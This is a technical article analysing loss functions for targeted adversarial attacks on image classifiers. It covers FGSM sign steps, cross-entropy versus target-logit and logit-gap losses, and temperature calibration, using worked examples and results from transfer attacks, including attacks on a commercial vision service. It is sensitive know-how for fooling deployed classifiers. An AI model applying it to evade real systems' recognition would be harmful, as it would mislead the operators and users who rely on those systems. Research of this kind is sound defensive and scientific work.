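With ε = 1 and no limits on the range of the inputs, A's logit falls by 4.5 to −0.5, B's falls by 2 to −1, and T's rises by 0.5 to 0.5. The classifier now outputs T, mostly because A's logit fell.

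For other values of ε, the logits are 4 − 4.5ε for A, 1 − 2ε for B and 0.5ε for T. T overtakes B at ε = 0.4, but the attack fails until T also overtakes A, which happens once ε passes 0.8. The table gives the probability and the loss along the way, with the gradient recomputed at each point and summed over its absolute values:

| ε | Logits of A, B, T | p_T | L_t | Sum of absolute gradient entries |
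|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.017 | 4.07 | 4.80 |
| 0.4 | 2.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.107 | 2.24 | 4.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.4, −0.6, 0.4 | 0.422 | 0.86 | 2.50 |
| 1 | −0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.629 | 0.46 | 1.51 |
| 2 | −5, −3, 1 | 0.980 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At ε = 1 the linear approximation predicts a drop of 4.80 in the loss, which is impossible because the loss starts at 4.07 and can't go below zero. The true drop is 3.60. When the logits are linear in the inputs, the true drop is never larger than the predicted one, because the loss that a targeted attacker lowers is convex and a convex function never lies below its tangent. The convexity comes from LSE, whose matrix of second derivatives is positive semidefinite, as Blanchard and colleagues note.

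Convexity also lets us check whether the step was the best available. If the gradient has the same signs at the end of the step as at the start, every input is already at the favourable end of its range, and because the loss is convex, no other point in the box has a lower loss. The signs match at ε = 1, so the single step finds the exact optimum.

At ε = 2 they no longer match. A's logit drops below B's once ε passes 1.2, and B then carries more weight than A. B's logit doesn't depend on the third input, while T's rises with it, so the attacker should now raise that input instead of lowering it further. Moving it by −1.5 instead of −2 would reduce the loss from about 0.021 to 0.015. The single step moves it the full −2 because it uses the weights from the starting point, where A had nearly all the probability. The attack still succeeds here by a large margin, but if B had been closer to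 winning, the outdated weights could have made it fail.

### Reasons to choose cross-entropy

People most often use cross-entropy because it is convenient. The training code for a classifier already starts its backward pass from p − e_y, and replacing the correct label y with the target t gives the targeted gradient. This doesn't show that cross-entropy makes the best attack, and Roth and colleagues state that the loss used to find adversarial examples can differ from the training loss.

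A better argument is that the attacker wants a high target probability, and L_t is lowest exactly where that probability is highest. Minimising L_t over the ball would therefore give the image that the classifier most confidently assigns to t. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) uses the same objective for its targeted attacks, maximising z_t minus the log-sum-exp, which is −L_t. Its attacks work without access to the network's gradients, so the choice cannot depend on how those gradients behave. For untargeted attacks, it uses a difference between two logits instead.

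A high target probability doesn't guarantee that the classifier outputs the target label. With probabilities of 0.45 for the target and 0.50 and 0.05 for two rivals, the attack fails. With 0.40 for the target and 0.30 for each rival, it succeeds, even though L_t is higher. This can happen because L_t depends on the rivals' total probability, while the label depends on whether any single rival has a higher probability than the target.

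The weighting of the rivals is a more distinctive advantage. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 logits that could beat the target, and most are too low to matter. A rival whose logit is 10 below the leader's gets less than one twenty-thousandth of the leader's weight. The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which rivals are dangerous, and if two are nearly level, both affect the gradient. In the worked example, A had about 20 times B's weight at the start, which was reasonable because its logit was 3 higher. An attack that recomputed the gradient after each small step would also shift weight to B when B became the stronger rival.

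The gradient in the logits is also large when the attack begins. As long as some rival is at least as probable as the target, p_t is at most one half, so the factor 1 − p_t is at least one half, and it approaches 1 as the target becomes less probable. The input gradient can still be small if the rivals' average gradient is close to the target's, but the loss's factor 1 − p_t doesn't make it small.

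Ozbulak and colleagues describe the same behaviour by dividing images into three regions. In the first, some class r other than the target has a probability of at least 0.9, and the gradient is approximately ∇z_r − ∇z_t. The worked example starts in this region, with a probability of 0.936 for A. The approximation gives (0.5, −2, 1, 1.5), and the true gradient is (0.49, −1.92, 0.89, 1.50). In the second region, no class reaches 0.9, and several non-target classes can contribute to the gradient. In the third, the target has a probability of at least 0.9, and the gradient approaches zero as that probability approaches 1.

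Their experiments support the claim that cross-entropy gets off to a fast start. They attacked a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and counted the steps needed before the network's output first changed to the target. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every step so that the absolute changes to the pixels added up to the same total:

| Direction of each step | Average steps to reach the target |
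|---|---|
| Gradient of cross-entropy | 55 |
| Gradient of the target's logit alone | 80 |
| Gradients of the target's logit and its strongest rival's | 95 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 116 |

The first three rows favour cross-entropy, although individual pictures varied widely, with standard deviations of 28 to 52 steps across the four methods. The last row shows that this result doesn't carry over to FGSM, since taking signs made cross-entropy the slowest method. That isn't surprising when the total absolute change is fixed, because a sign step changes unimportant pixels as much as important ones. Under an L-infinity limit, changing the unimportant pixels doesn't reduce how much the important ones can change. Ozbulak and colleagues didn't take the signs of the other gradients, so their results don't show which loss gives the best sign step.

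FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so in exact arithmetic the weighting of the rival classes is the only advantage above that can change the image it produces. A large gradient helps when small entries would otherwise round to zero, or when an attack also uses the size of the entries.

### How the untargeted loss behaves

The untargeted attack uses the same formula with the correct label y in place of t, and raises the loss instead of lowering it. Its gradient is

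∇L_y = (1 − p_y) × (average gradient of the wrong classes − ∇z_y)

where the average again weights each class by its share of the remaining probability. The factor in front is now small at the start, because a good classifier usually gives the correct label a high probability. Croce and Hein identify this as a weakness of cross-entropy in untargeted attacks. As p_y approaches 1, the probability of every other class approaches 0, and the whole gradient goes with them.

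Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, write the loss in a form that shows how quickly this happens. They define a margin m as the label's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the other logits, which gives

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

The factor is then 1 / (1 + exp(m)). It equals 0.5 when m is 0, about 0.0067 when m is 5 and about 0.000045 when m is 10. Once the margin is large, each additional unit of margin divides the gradient by about 2.7.

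Barron and colleagues were studying training, in which a vanishing gradient means that the network has already learned the example. An untargeted attacker faces the same small gradient before the attack has achieved anything. For a targeted attacker, the margin of the target starts out negative, and the gradient fades only after the attack has succeeded:

| Attack | Factor | Before success | After success |
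|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 − p_y | Near 0 if the model is confident | At least 0.5 |
| Targeted | 1 − p_t | At least 0.5 | Falls towards 0 |

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) work through the same four cases. They sort the logits from highest to lowest and rewrite the gradient in terms of the gaps between adjacent logits. For an attack that hasn't yet succeeded, they give the gap between the top two logits a coefficient of 1 − p_1 if the attack is untargeted and p_1 − p_t if it is targeted, where p_1 is the highest probability and p_t is the target's. The terms in their sum for the targeted case add up to p_1 instead, but the difference is negligible when the target is improbable, and the coefficient is large either way if the model is confident. They tested only untargeted attacks, so the evidence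 for the targeted half of the comparison is algebraic.

If the attacker in the worked example merely wanted to get away from A, the untargeted gradient would be

∇L_A ≈ (−0.009, 0.081, −0.110, −0.002)

The absolute entries of the untargeted gradient add up to 0.20, about one twenty-fourth of the targeted total of 4.80. The untargeted rule adds the sign of its gradient, so its step is (−, +, −, −). This is the same as the targeted step, so both rules change the image in the same way despite the difference in gradient size.

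For the untargeted attack, the linear approximation predicts that the loss on A will rise by 0.20 at ε = 1, but it rises by 1.40. This error also follows from convexity. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so when the logits are linear, an untargeted attack does at least as well as predicted and a targeted attack does at most as well. The size of the predicted change is therefore a poor way to compare the two attacks. When a classifier is confident, its tiny gradient can make an untargeted attack look hopeless even though a moderate step would succeed.

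### Why the two attacks coincide with two classes

With only two classes, the average over wrong classes has one member, and the two gradients become

∇L_y = p_t ∇(z_t − z_y)

∇L_t = −p_y ∇(z_t − z_y)

The untargeted rule adds the sign of the first and the targeted rule subtracts the sign of the second, so both steps are

δ = ε sign(∇(z_t − z_y))

provided neither probability is exactly zero.

The sizes of the two gradients can still differ greatly. If the worked example had no class B, A would have a probability of about 0.982 and T about 0.018, and the targeted gradient would be about 55 times as large as the untargeted one. FGSM moves the input equally far with either loss, whereas an attack that moved it in proportion to the gradient, with the same multiplier for both losses, would move it about 55 times as far with the targeted loss.

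*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that many classifiers in its field are binary, separating malicious files from benign ones or spam from legitimate mail. For cross-entropy, targeted attacks on these classifiers don't raise a separate question of which loss to use.

With three classes the steps may coincide, as they did in the worked example, though only narrowly. The fourth entry of the untargeted gradient was only −0.002 because the contributions from B and T nearly cancelled: raising the fourth input increases B's logit relative to A's, while lowering it increases T's relative to A's. If B's starting logit had been 1.2 instead of 1, B's contribution would have been slightly larger, and the untargeted step would have raised the fourth input instead of lowering it.

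At ε = 1 the results would then have been completely different:

| Attack | Step | Final logits of A, B, T | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | (−, +, −, +) | 0.5, 1.2, −1.5 | B |
| Targeted at T | (−, +, −, −) | −0.5, −0.8, 0.5 | T |

Both attacks achieve their own goals, but the untargeted one leaves T in last place. An attacker who needs T can't rely on pushing the image away from A, because the untargeted loss favours whichever wrong class is already the most probable. Halving all the logits in this version of the example would spread the weight more evenly between B and T, and the untargeted step would go back to lowering the fourth input. The predicted label would stay the same for every input, so this difference in scale can't be detected from the classifier's output labels.

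### After the target has won

The weakness of targeted cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks once the target is ahead. In the worked example, the absolute values of its entries sum to 2.50 when T and A are tied, but to only 0.09 at ε = 2. With a single rival class, the factor that scales the gradient is about 0.0025 at a logit lead of 6 and about 0.000000002 at a lead of 20.

Weng and colleagues observed the effect in a multi-step attack. They tracked the average logits of 50 adversarial examples for a ResNet-50 as the attack progressed. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over its rivals grew rapidly in the first few steps, then stayed about the same as the logits of the target and its rivals fell together. They attribute this plateau to the softmax, which gives the target a probability of almost 1 once the lead reaches a value such as 10.

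One of their remedies divides all the logits by a constant, called a temperature, before computing the loss. At a temperature of 5, a lead of 10 becomes 2, and with a single rival the factor rises from 0.000045 to about 0.12. With temperatures of 5 and 20, the lead kept growing as the attack continued.

The fading gradient can't be the whole explanation if the attack uses signs. Multiplying every entry by 0.000045 leaves the signs unchanged, so in exact arithmetic each step would still be full-sized and point in a direction that lowers the loss. Momentum is one possible cause. Many iterated attacks combine the current gradient with earlier ones before taking the sign. Unless the attack first rescales each gradient to a standard size, the large early gradients can outweigh the small recent ones, and the steps may keep following directions that are no longer useful. Another possible cause is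 that small entries are rounded to zero.

A gradient that fades after the attack succeeds matters little if the attacker only wants a known network to output t. A larger gap between the target's logit and the others is useful when the image must also fool a different network or survive some alteration. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that cross-entropy produces weaker examples for these purposes because it can't push the target's logit much further once the target has nearly all the probability. FGSM computes its only gradient at the original image, where the network does not yet predict t, so this fading affects the iterated version but not the single step.

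## The case for raising the target's logit alone

Once the target has won, the cross-entropy gradient fades because the log-sum-exp term almost cancels the target's own logit. Dropping that term removes the problem and leaves the target-logit loss:

target-logit loss = −z_t

Its input gradient is −∇z_t, so the one-step attack becomes x′ = x + ε sign(∇z_t), before clipping.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue for this loss in attacks that take many steps and have to transfer to another network. They compare the derivatives of the two losses with respect to the target's logit:

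cross-entropy: −1 + p_t

target-logit loss: −1

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit tends to zero as the attack succeeds. If the loss is instead the negative of that logit, the derivative is −1 at every step, so the attack can keep raising the logit. A higher logit should help the attack transfer, because a second network scores the image somewhat differently, and the target is more likely to remain the top class there if its lead is large.

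The target-logit loss also has a derivative of zero with respect to each rival's logit, where cross-entropy has p_j. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and may interfere with raising the target's logit. This is the more doubtful part of the case, but it is the part that matters for FGSM. In the worked example with classes A, B and T, p_t starts at 0.017, so the derivative with respect to the target's logit is −0.983 for cross-entropy and −1 for the target-logit loss. These values are almost equal, so nearly all the difference between the two losses' steps comes from the rivals' logits.

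### What happens to the worked example

T's logit gradient is (0.5, 1, 1, −1), so the target-logit step has signs (+, +, +, −). Cross-entropy gave (−, +, −, −). The results are far apart:

| ε | A, B, T after the cross-entropy step | Output | A, B, T after the target-logit step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5, −1, 0.5 | T | 5.5, 1, 3.5 | A |
| 2 | −5, −3, 1 | T | 7, 1, 7 | Tie of A and T |
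| 2.5 | −7.25, −4, 1.25 | T | 7.75, 1, 8.75 | T |

At ε = 1, the target-logit step raises T to 3.5, seven times as high as the cross-entropy step does, but still fails because A rises to 5.5. The target-logit step needs an ε above 2, while the cross-entropy step needs only 0.8. Each unit of ε closes the gap between A and T by 2 with the target-logit step and by 5 with the cross-entropy step.

The logits in this example are linear in the inputs, so the linear approximation is exact, and the step raises T's logit as far as the ball allows. The attack still fails, because the model assigns the label T only when T's logit is higher than all the others.

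The two steps differ at the first and third inputs. Raising the first input by 1 adds 0.5 to T and 1 to A, and raising the third by 1 adds 1 to T and 2 to A. In general, the two losses lead to opposite changes to a pixel only if the change that raises the target's logit raises the rivals' weighted average by more. This probably happens mostly when the target resembles the class that the network already predicts. For example, sharpening the fur in a photograph of a golden retriever may raise the logit for "Labrador", but it probably raises the logit for "golden retriever" more.

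The example exaggerates the disadvantage of raising z_t alone, because z_t, unlike a probability, changes when every logit shifts by the same amount. Subtracting the average of the three logits from each leaves every probability unchanged for every input, but it changes T's logit gradient to about (−0.33, 1, 0, −1.17). The target-logit step is then (−, +, 0, −), and it succeeds once ε passes 1. Two classifiers with identical probabilities can therefore give different FGSM images under this loss, which can't happen with cross-entropy.

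Trained networks are probably closer to the centred version. Weng and colleagues assume that the last-layer weights of all the classes add up to almost zero. This is plausible under cross-entropy training because the gradient in the logits sums to zero, so an ordinary gradient step doesn't change the total of the class weights, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the initial total. If the total is zero, the average logit hardly changes with the pixels, and raising z_t amounts to raising the target above the average class. That is a more sensible aim than the uncentred example suggests, but still not quite the right one, because on ImageNet the class that the attacker has to beat makes up only a thousandth of the average.

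### The transfer experiments

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, each with a target class specified by the dataset. They computed the adversarial examples on one network, the surrogate, and tested them on another, the victim. The limit ε was 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, each sign step moved the pixels by 2, and the attacks ran for 300 steps. Every attack also used three standard techniques to improve transfer: momentum, gradient smoothing that imitates small shifts of the image, and random resizing and padding at each step.

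The table gives the percentage of images that the victim assigned to the target class after 20, 100 and 300 steps:

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Target-logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
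| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

These differences become large only after many steps. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the target-logit loss leads by 2.4 percentage points after 20 steps, 23.9 after 100 and 29.9 after 300. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody had noticed how well such a simple loss transfers because earlier studies had typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer.

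The advantage nearly vanishes when transfer is easy. If the attacker computes the example on several networks, some of which resemble the victim, cross-entropy succeeds on 87.7% of images after 100 steps and the target-logit loss on 88.1%. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system, was much harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues sent it 100 images and counted a success if the target appeared anywhere in the list of labels it returned. The success rate was 18% with the target-logit loss and 7% with cross-entropy. Both losses succeeded 51% of the time at the untargeted goal of removing the correct label from the list.

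They also tested Po+Trip, an earlier remedy for the fading gradient that replaces cross-entropy with a distance that makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds. Its success rate when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 54.7%, better than cross-entropy but much lower than the target-logit loss. With a varied set of surrogates, it did worse than cross-entropy.

An unbounded loss can be hard to combine with other loss terms. *Self-universality*, a technique that makes a perturbation work on small crops of the image as well as on the whole, adds a term for the similarity between the network's internal features in the two cases. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports that this term helped less alongside the target-logit loss. It attributes this to scale, since the similarity has a maximum while −z_t can fall without limit and outweigh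 it.

### Keeping the rivals but slowing the fade

Weng and colleagues kept cross-entropy and divided the logits by a temperature before computing it. Their tests with different temperatures help to separate the two halves of the case. These are the success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, in a set-up that closely follows the one above:

| Loss | After 20 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
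| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.5 | 13.2% | 19.5% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 1 (no change) | 27.0% | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 2 | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 5 | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 20 | 30.4% | 74.3% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 100 | 30.0% | 72.3% |
| Target-logit loss | 31.4% | 71.8% |

The last two rows are close because, at a very high temperature, the softmax gives each of the N classes a probability of about 1/N, whatever its logit. The gradient of cross-entropy is then roughly the average logit gradient minus the target's, all divided by the temperature. If the class weights sum to zero, the average drops out, leaving −∇z_t divided by the temperature. Taking signs removes the effect of the division, so the steps are nearly the same as with −z_t as the loss.

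The target-logit loss is therefore one end of a scale, with ordinary cross-entropy partway along it. A temperature of 5 did best in this test, beating the target-logit loss by 6 points, which suggests that giving the strongest rivals some extra weight is useful. This benefit depends on the surrogate, though. When examples were transferred from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, a temperature of 5 gave only 7.8%, against 13.8% at a temperature of 20 and 13.9% for the target-logit loss.

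To avoid picking a temperature for each network, Weng and colleagues also tried dividing the logits by the current gap between the two highest. Once the target has the highest logit, its scaled lead over the runner-up is always 1. Its probability therefore can't exceed 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and the factor 1 − p_t can't drop below about 0.27. This margin calibration reached 76.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and 14.5% from VGG-16.

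The choice of target class affects the comparison as well. Both teams varied the target's rank in the network's predictions for the original image, from the second most likely class down to the least likely:

| Target's original rank | Cross-entropy (Zhao and colleagues) | Target logit (Zhao and colleagues) | Cross-entropy (Weng and colleagues) | Target logit (Weng and colleagues) | Temperature 5 (Weng and colleagues) |
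|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% | 77.4% | 83.7% | 91.3% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% | 58.6% | 83.2% | 88.7% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% | 26.9% | 74.5% | 77.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 58.8% |

In the first team's results, cross-entropy does better than the target-logit loss when the target is the second-ranked class. This fits the golden retriever argument, since the second-ranked class is often much like the top-ranked one. The second team didn't reproduce this result. Their target-logit figures agree with the first team's to within two points, but their cross-entropy figures are 12 to 23 points lower, although they built on the first team's code. It would be unwise to rely much on the reversal. Both teams found that the target-logit loss does much better for unlikely targets.

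Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, pointed out that the spread of the logits also differs between networks. They divide the logits by

(highest logit − mean logit) / (2 × standard deviation of the logits)

and then apply cross-entropy as usual. They averaged success over 16 victims, including several transformer networks that are hard to attack from the older convolutional surrogates:

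| Surrogate | Target logit | Temperature 5 | Margin | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| ResNet-50, trained on adversarial examples | 55.7% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 25.4% | 26.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.4% |

The normalised version was the best of the four losses for three surrogates, but beat the next best by at most 1.8 points. When combined with a technique that averages gradients over copies of the image with scaled-down pixel values, it did slightly worse than the target-logit loss for all four surrogates. Once an attack avoids the fading gradient, the choice of loss seems to matter only modestly.

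More recent work on targeted transfer has focused more on transforming the image than on the loss. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, found that specialised losses fail to produce targeted transfer unless the attack also transforms the image at each step. Using margin-calibrated cross-entropy for 900 steps, they raised average success from 68.8% to 83.0% by improving the transformation. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) still lists the target-logit loss and logit calibration among the main objectives for targeted transfer. In its tests, average success ranged from 8.7% to 56.6% across attacks it classes as input transformations, a much wider range than across calibrated losses. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) applies the fading-gradient argument to untargeted attacks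 on satellite and aerial images, replacing cross-entropy with a loss that lowers the correct class's logit.

### Does the constant gradient explain the gain?

The transfer results are solid, but it isn't clear that the fading gradient explains them, since these attacks keep only the signs of the gradient's entries. Momentum is unlikely to make the gradient's size matter, because the formula Zhao and colleagues give divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the running total. If their program follows the formula, a gradient a million times smaller has the same influence, unless some of its entries round to zero.

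Liu and colleagues also found evidence against treating gradient size as a general guide to transfer. Holding the loss fixed, they measured the average gradient size over 900 steps for many image transformations and compared it with the attack's success on other networks. When they adjusted the strength of a single transformation, gradient size and success often rose together, but across different transformations the correlation was weak. This evidence is indirect because they didn't vary the loss.

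The direction of the step may matter more. Once the surrogate ranks the target first, cross-entropy puts most of its remaining weight on the class ranked second. The victim network may have a different runner-up, so steps against the surrogate's runner-up could do little to the victim. A high temperature spreads the weight over all classes, so the step mainly adds features of the target. This would explain why a temperature helps even when the attack discards gradient size, and why a temperature of 2 already beat ordinary cross-entropy after 20 steps. No experiment here separates the change in direction from the effects of rounding, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

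Rounding is also relevant to the limit that, according to Ozbulak and colleagues, cross-entropy puts on the target's logit. In their 250-step attacks on ResNet-50, that logit levelled off with cross-entropy, even when they used the sign of the gradient. They also trained a small network to separate two rings of points in a plane and mapped the gradient at every point. With cross-entropy, the gradient was zero in the middle of the target's region. Taking signs made this zero-gradient area smaller but didn't remove it, while the target-logit loss had a non-zero gradient everywhere.

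In exact arithmetic the sign steps would never stop, but in practice they stop when the computer rounds the gradient's entries to zero. Cross-entropy also depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering every other logit by 5 reduces it exactly as much as raising the target's by 5. The target can therefore have a very large lead even when its own logit is modest.

### From hundreds of steps to one

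None of these experiments tests a single targeted step on the network that the attacker wants to fool. The transfer tests take multiple steps and compute the gradients on a different network. The number of steps is the more serious difference, because the gradient fading that the target-logit loss avoids doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only one gradient. Most of the advantage that Zhao and colleagues found appears only after 20 steps.

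Logit calibration could change a single step, because a temperature alters how the gradient divides its weight among the rivals. It makes no difference in the worked example. A has a higher logit than B, so A gets more than half of the rivals' weight at any finite temperature, which is enough to keep all four signs the same. With 1,000 classes some signs would surely change, but it is unclear from the transfer results whether the attacked network would then be more likely to output the target.

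One test by Zhao and colleagues comes closer, because they apparently tested each perturbation on the same network that produced it. For each target class, they computed a single perturbation from a plain grey image, using 300 steps and an ε of 16, and added it to all 1,000 photographs. On VGG-16, the photographs were classified as the target 65.9% of the time with the target-logit loss and 20.1% with cross-entropy. On ResNet-50, the rates were 22.8% and 9.2%. The perturbation had to work on images that the attacker didn't use to compute it, which again favours a strong general pattern for the target. FGSM computes a new perturbation for each image, so it can exploit whatever rival class that image has.

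For ordinary attacks on the network itself, Ozbulak and colleagues' results favour cross-entropy, both with equal-sized steps and with the same fixed multiplier on both gradients. With the fixed multiplier, cross-entropy reached the target in 114 steps on average, and the target's logit alone took 134. Those attacks also took many steps, however, and the target-logit version didn't use signs. Yu and colleagues compared five losses in a multi-step sign attack, but did not include −z_t. The best guide to the single step is therefore the algebra, which favours cross-entropy wherever the pixels that raise the target's logit raise its strongest rival's logit faster.

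## The case for the gap between the target and its strongest rival

Raising the target's logit alone fails when the strongest rival's logit rises faster. The obvious repair is to put that rival into the loss:

logit-gap loss = (largest rival logit) − z_t

Carlini and Wagner recommend this gap as the loss for targeted attacks. The gap is positive while some rival is ahead of the target and negative once the classifier outputs the target, so its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still defines success this way for untargeted attacks, comparing the highest-scoring wrong class with the correct one.

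With more than two classes, the value of cross-entropy doesn't always determine whether the target is the most probable class. If L_t is below log 2, or about 0.69, the target has more than half the probability, so it is the most probable class. If L_t is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the target has less than 1/K of the probability, so some other class has more. Between these values, either outcome is possible. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this range runs from about 0.69 to 6.91.

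### Seven losses compared

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in their search for the smallest L2 change that produces the chosen label. The search minimises the distance plus a constant c times the loss, and each loss is meant to be zero or less once the attack has succeeded. The table gives the average L2 distance, with the success rate in brackets, from 1,000 attacks on handwritten digits with random target classes. A superscript plus means that negative values become zero, and softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) is a smooth version of this.

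| Loss | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy, with a constant | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2: (largest rival probability − p_t)⁺ | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3: softplus(largest rival probability − p_t) − log 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4: (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
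| f5: probably −log(2p_t) | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f6: (largest rival logit − z_t)⁺ | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7: softplus(largest rival logit − z_t) − log 2 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The columns are three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of variables writes each pixel as a function whose output always stays in that range. Clipped descent applies the limits inside the loss, and projected descent clips the image after every step.

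The averages cover only successful attacks, so f2's lower average (3.22, compared with 3.47 for f6) doesn't show that f2 is better. It

 leaves out the 56% of f2's attacks that failed, which were probably the harder ones. With the hardest target for each image, f2 succeeded on only 18% to 53% of images and f4 on 24% to 35%, while f1, f5 and f6 never failed.

In these figures, cross-entropy (f1) did better than the losses built directly on probabilities, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer. Attacks using f1 always succeeded, while attacks using those other losses often failed. Cross-entropy still has a real disadvantage, because it required changes 18% to 34% larger than the logit gap did across the easiest, random and hardest targets.

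The result for f5 is even harder to reconcile with a general case against cross-entropy. The printed formula, −log(2p_t − 2), takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it must contain a misprint. The intended formula is probably −log(2p_t), which reaches zero when p_t is one half. This equals L_t − log 2, so it has the same gradient as L_t. If so, a form of target cross-entropy came within 7% of the logit gap in every comparison.

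### Is the cross-entropy gradient tiny at the start?

Carlini and Wagner's explanation depends on the constant c, which sets how much the loss counts relative to distance. If c is too small, the image never changes from its starting point. If c is too large, the search lowers the loss quickly but gives too little weight to distance. A single value of c can work for the whole search only if the loss's gradient stays roughly the same size.

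They report that the average gradient of f1 was 2^−20 (about a millionth) around the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search would then be far too large by the end. For f4, the average c was a million. They also found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from the original to the adversarial image, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start.

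This describes p_t well, but not its logarithm. The derivative of p_t with respect to z_t is p_t(1 − p_t), while the derivative of −log p_t is p_t − 1:

| p_t | Derivative of p_t | Derivative of −log p_t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | −0.999999 |
| 0.017 | 0.017 | −0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The derivatives with respect to the rivals' logits differ by the same factor of p_t. As the target's probability rises from a millionth to one half, the derivative of −log p_t with respect to z_t only halves, so the explanation works for f4 but not for cross-entropy in exact arithmetic.

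Their measurement of 2^−20 suggests that f1, as they computed it, didn't behave like −log p_t. It can't have been equivalent to f4 either, since f1 always succeeded. The printed formula for f1 doesn't resolve this, because the minus sign in front of the cross-entropy would push the image away from the target. Rounding in the softmax might explain part of the discrepancy.

The probability gap, f2, has a further problem in targeted attacks. At the starting point of the worked example, where A, B and T have probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, its derivatives are about 0.076 for A's logit, −0.043 for B's and −0.033 for T's. Minimising f2 therefore gives more weight to raising B's logit than to raising T's. f2 falls when probability moves from the leader to another rival, which doesn't help an attacker who needs T.

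### What matters for a single sign step

FGSM has no distance term and no constant c, and it discards the size of the gradient. So in exact arithmetic, two losses give the same image if one is an increasing function of the other.

This reduces the seven losses to three. Both f4 and f5 fall as p_t rises, and so does f1 if it is target cross-entropy, so before success all three give the cross-entropy step. Likewise, f6 and f7 give the logit-gap step, and f2 and f3 give the probability-gap step. In the L2 search, f5 always succeeded while f4 failed on most images with the hardest target, but they are interchangeable as FGSM losses. Most of the differences that Carlini and Wagner measured are therefore no help in choosing a loss for FGSM.

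How well a loss works depends on the setting. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a difference of probabilities as the loss in untargeted, many-step sign attacks on 29 networks trained to resist attack. This loss was stronger than the logit gap against all 29, although the similar f2 had been among the worst in Carlini and Wagner's search. Sign steps remove the problem of choosing c, and raising the probability of a second wrong class does no harm in an untargeted attack.

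For FGSM, cross-entropy and the logit gap differ only in how they weight the rivals. The gap gives the strongest rival a weight of 1 and the others 0. Cross-entropy weights each rival by its share of the non-target probability, times a common factor that doesn't change the gradient's signs.

### Cross-entropy as a smoothed gap

The two losses are closely related because LSE(z) lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K. Subtracting z_t from each part gives, as long as a rival is ahead,

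logit gap ≤ L_t ≤ logit gap + log K

In the worked example, L_t is 4.07, which lies between the gap of 4 and the upper limit of 5.10. Cross-entropy is therefore a smoothed version of the gap. Every rival contributes to it, whereas the gap depends only on the strongest rival and switches when another overtakes it. Once the target has the largest logit, L_t stays above zero, while the gap can keep falling without limit.

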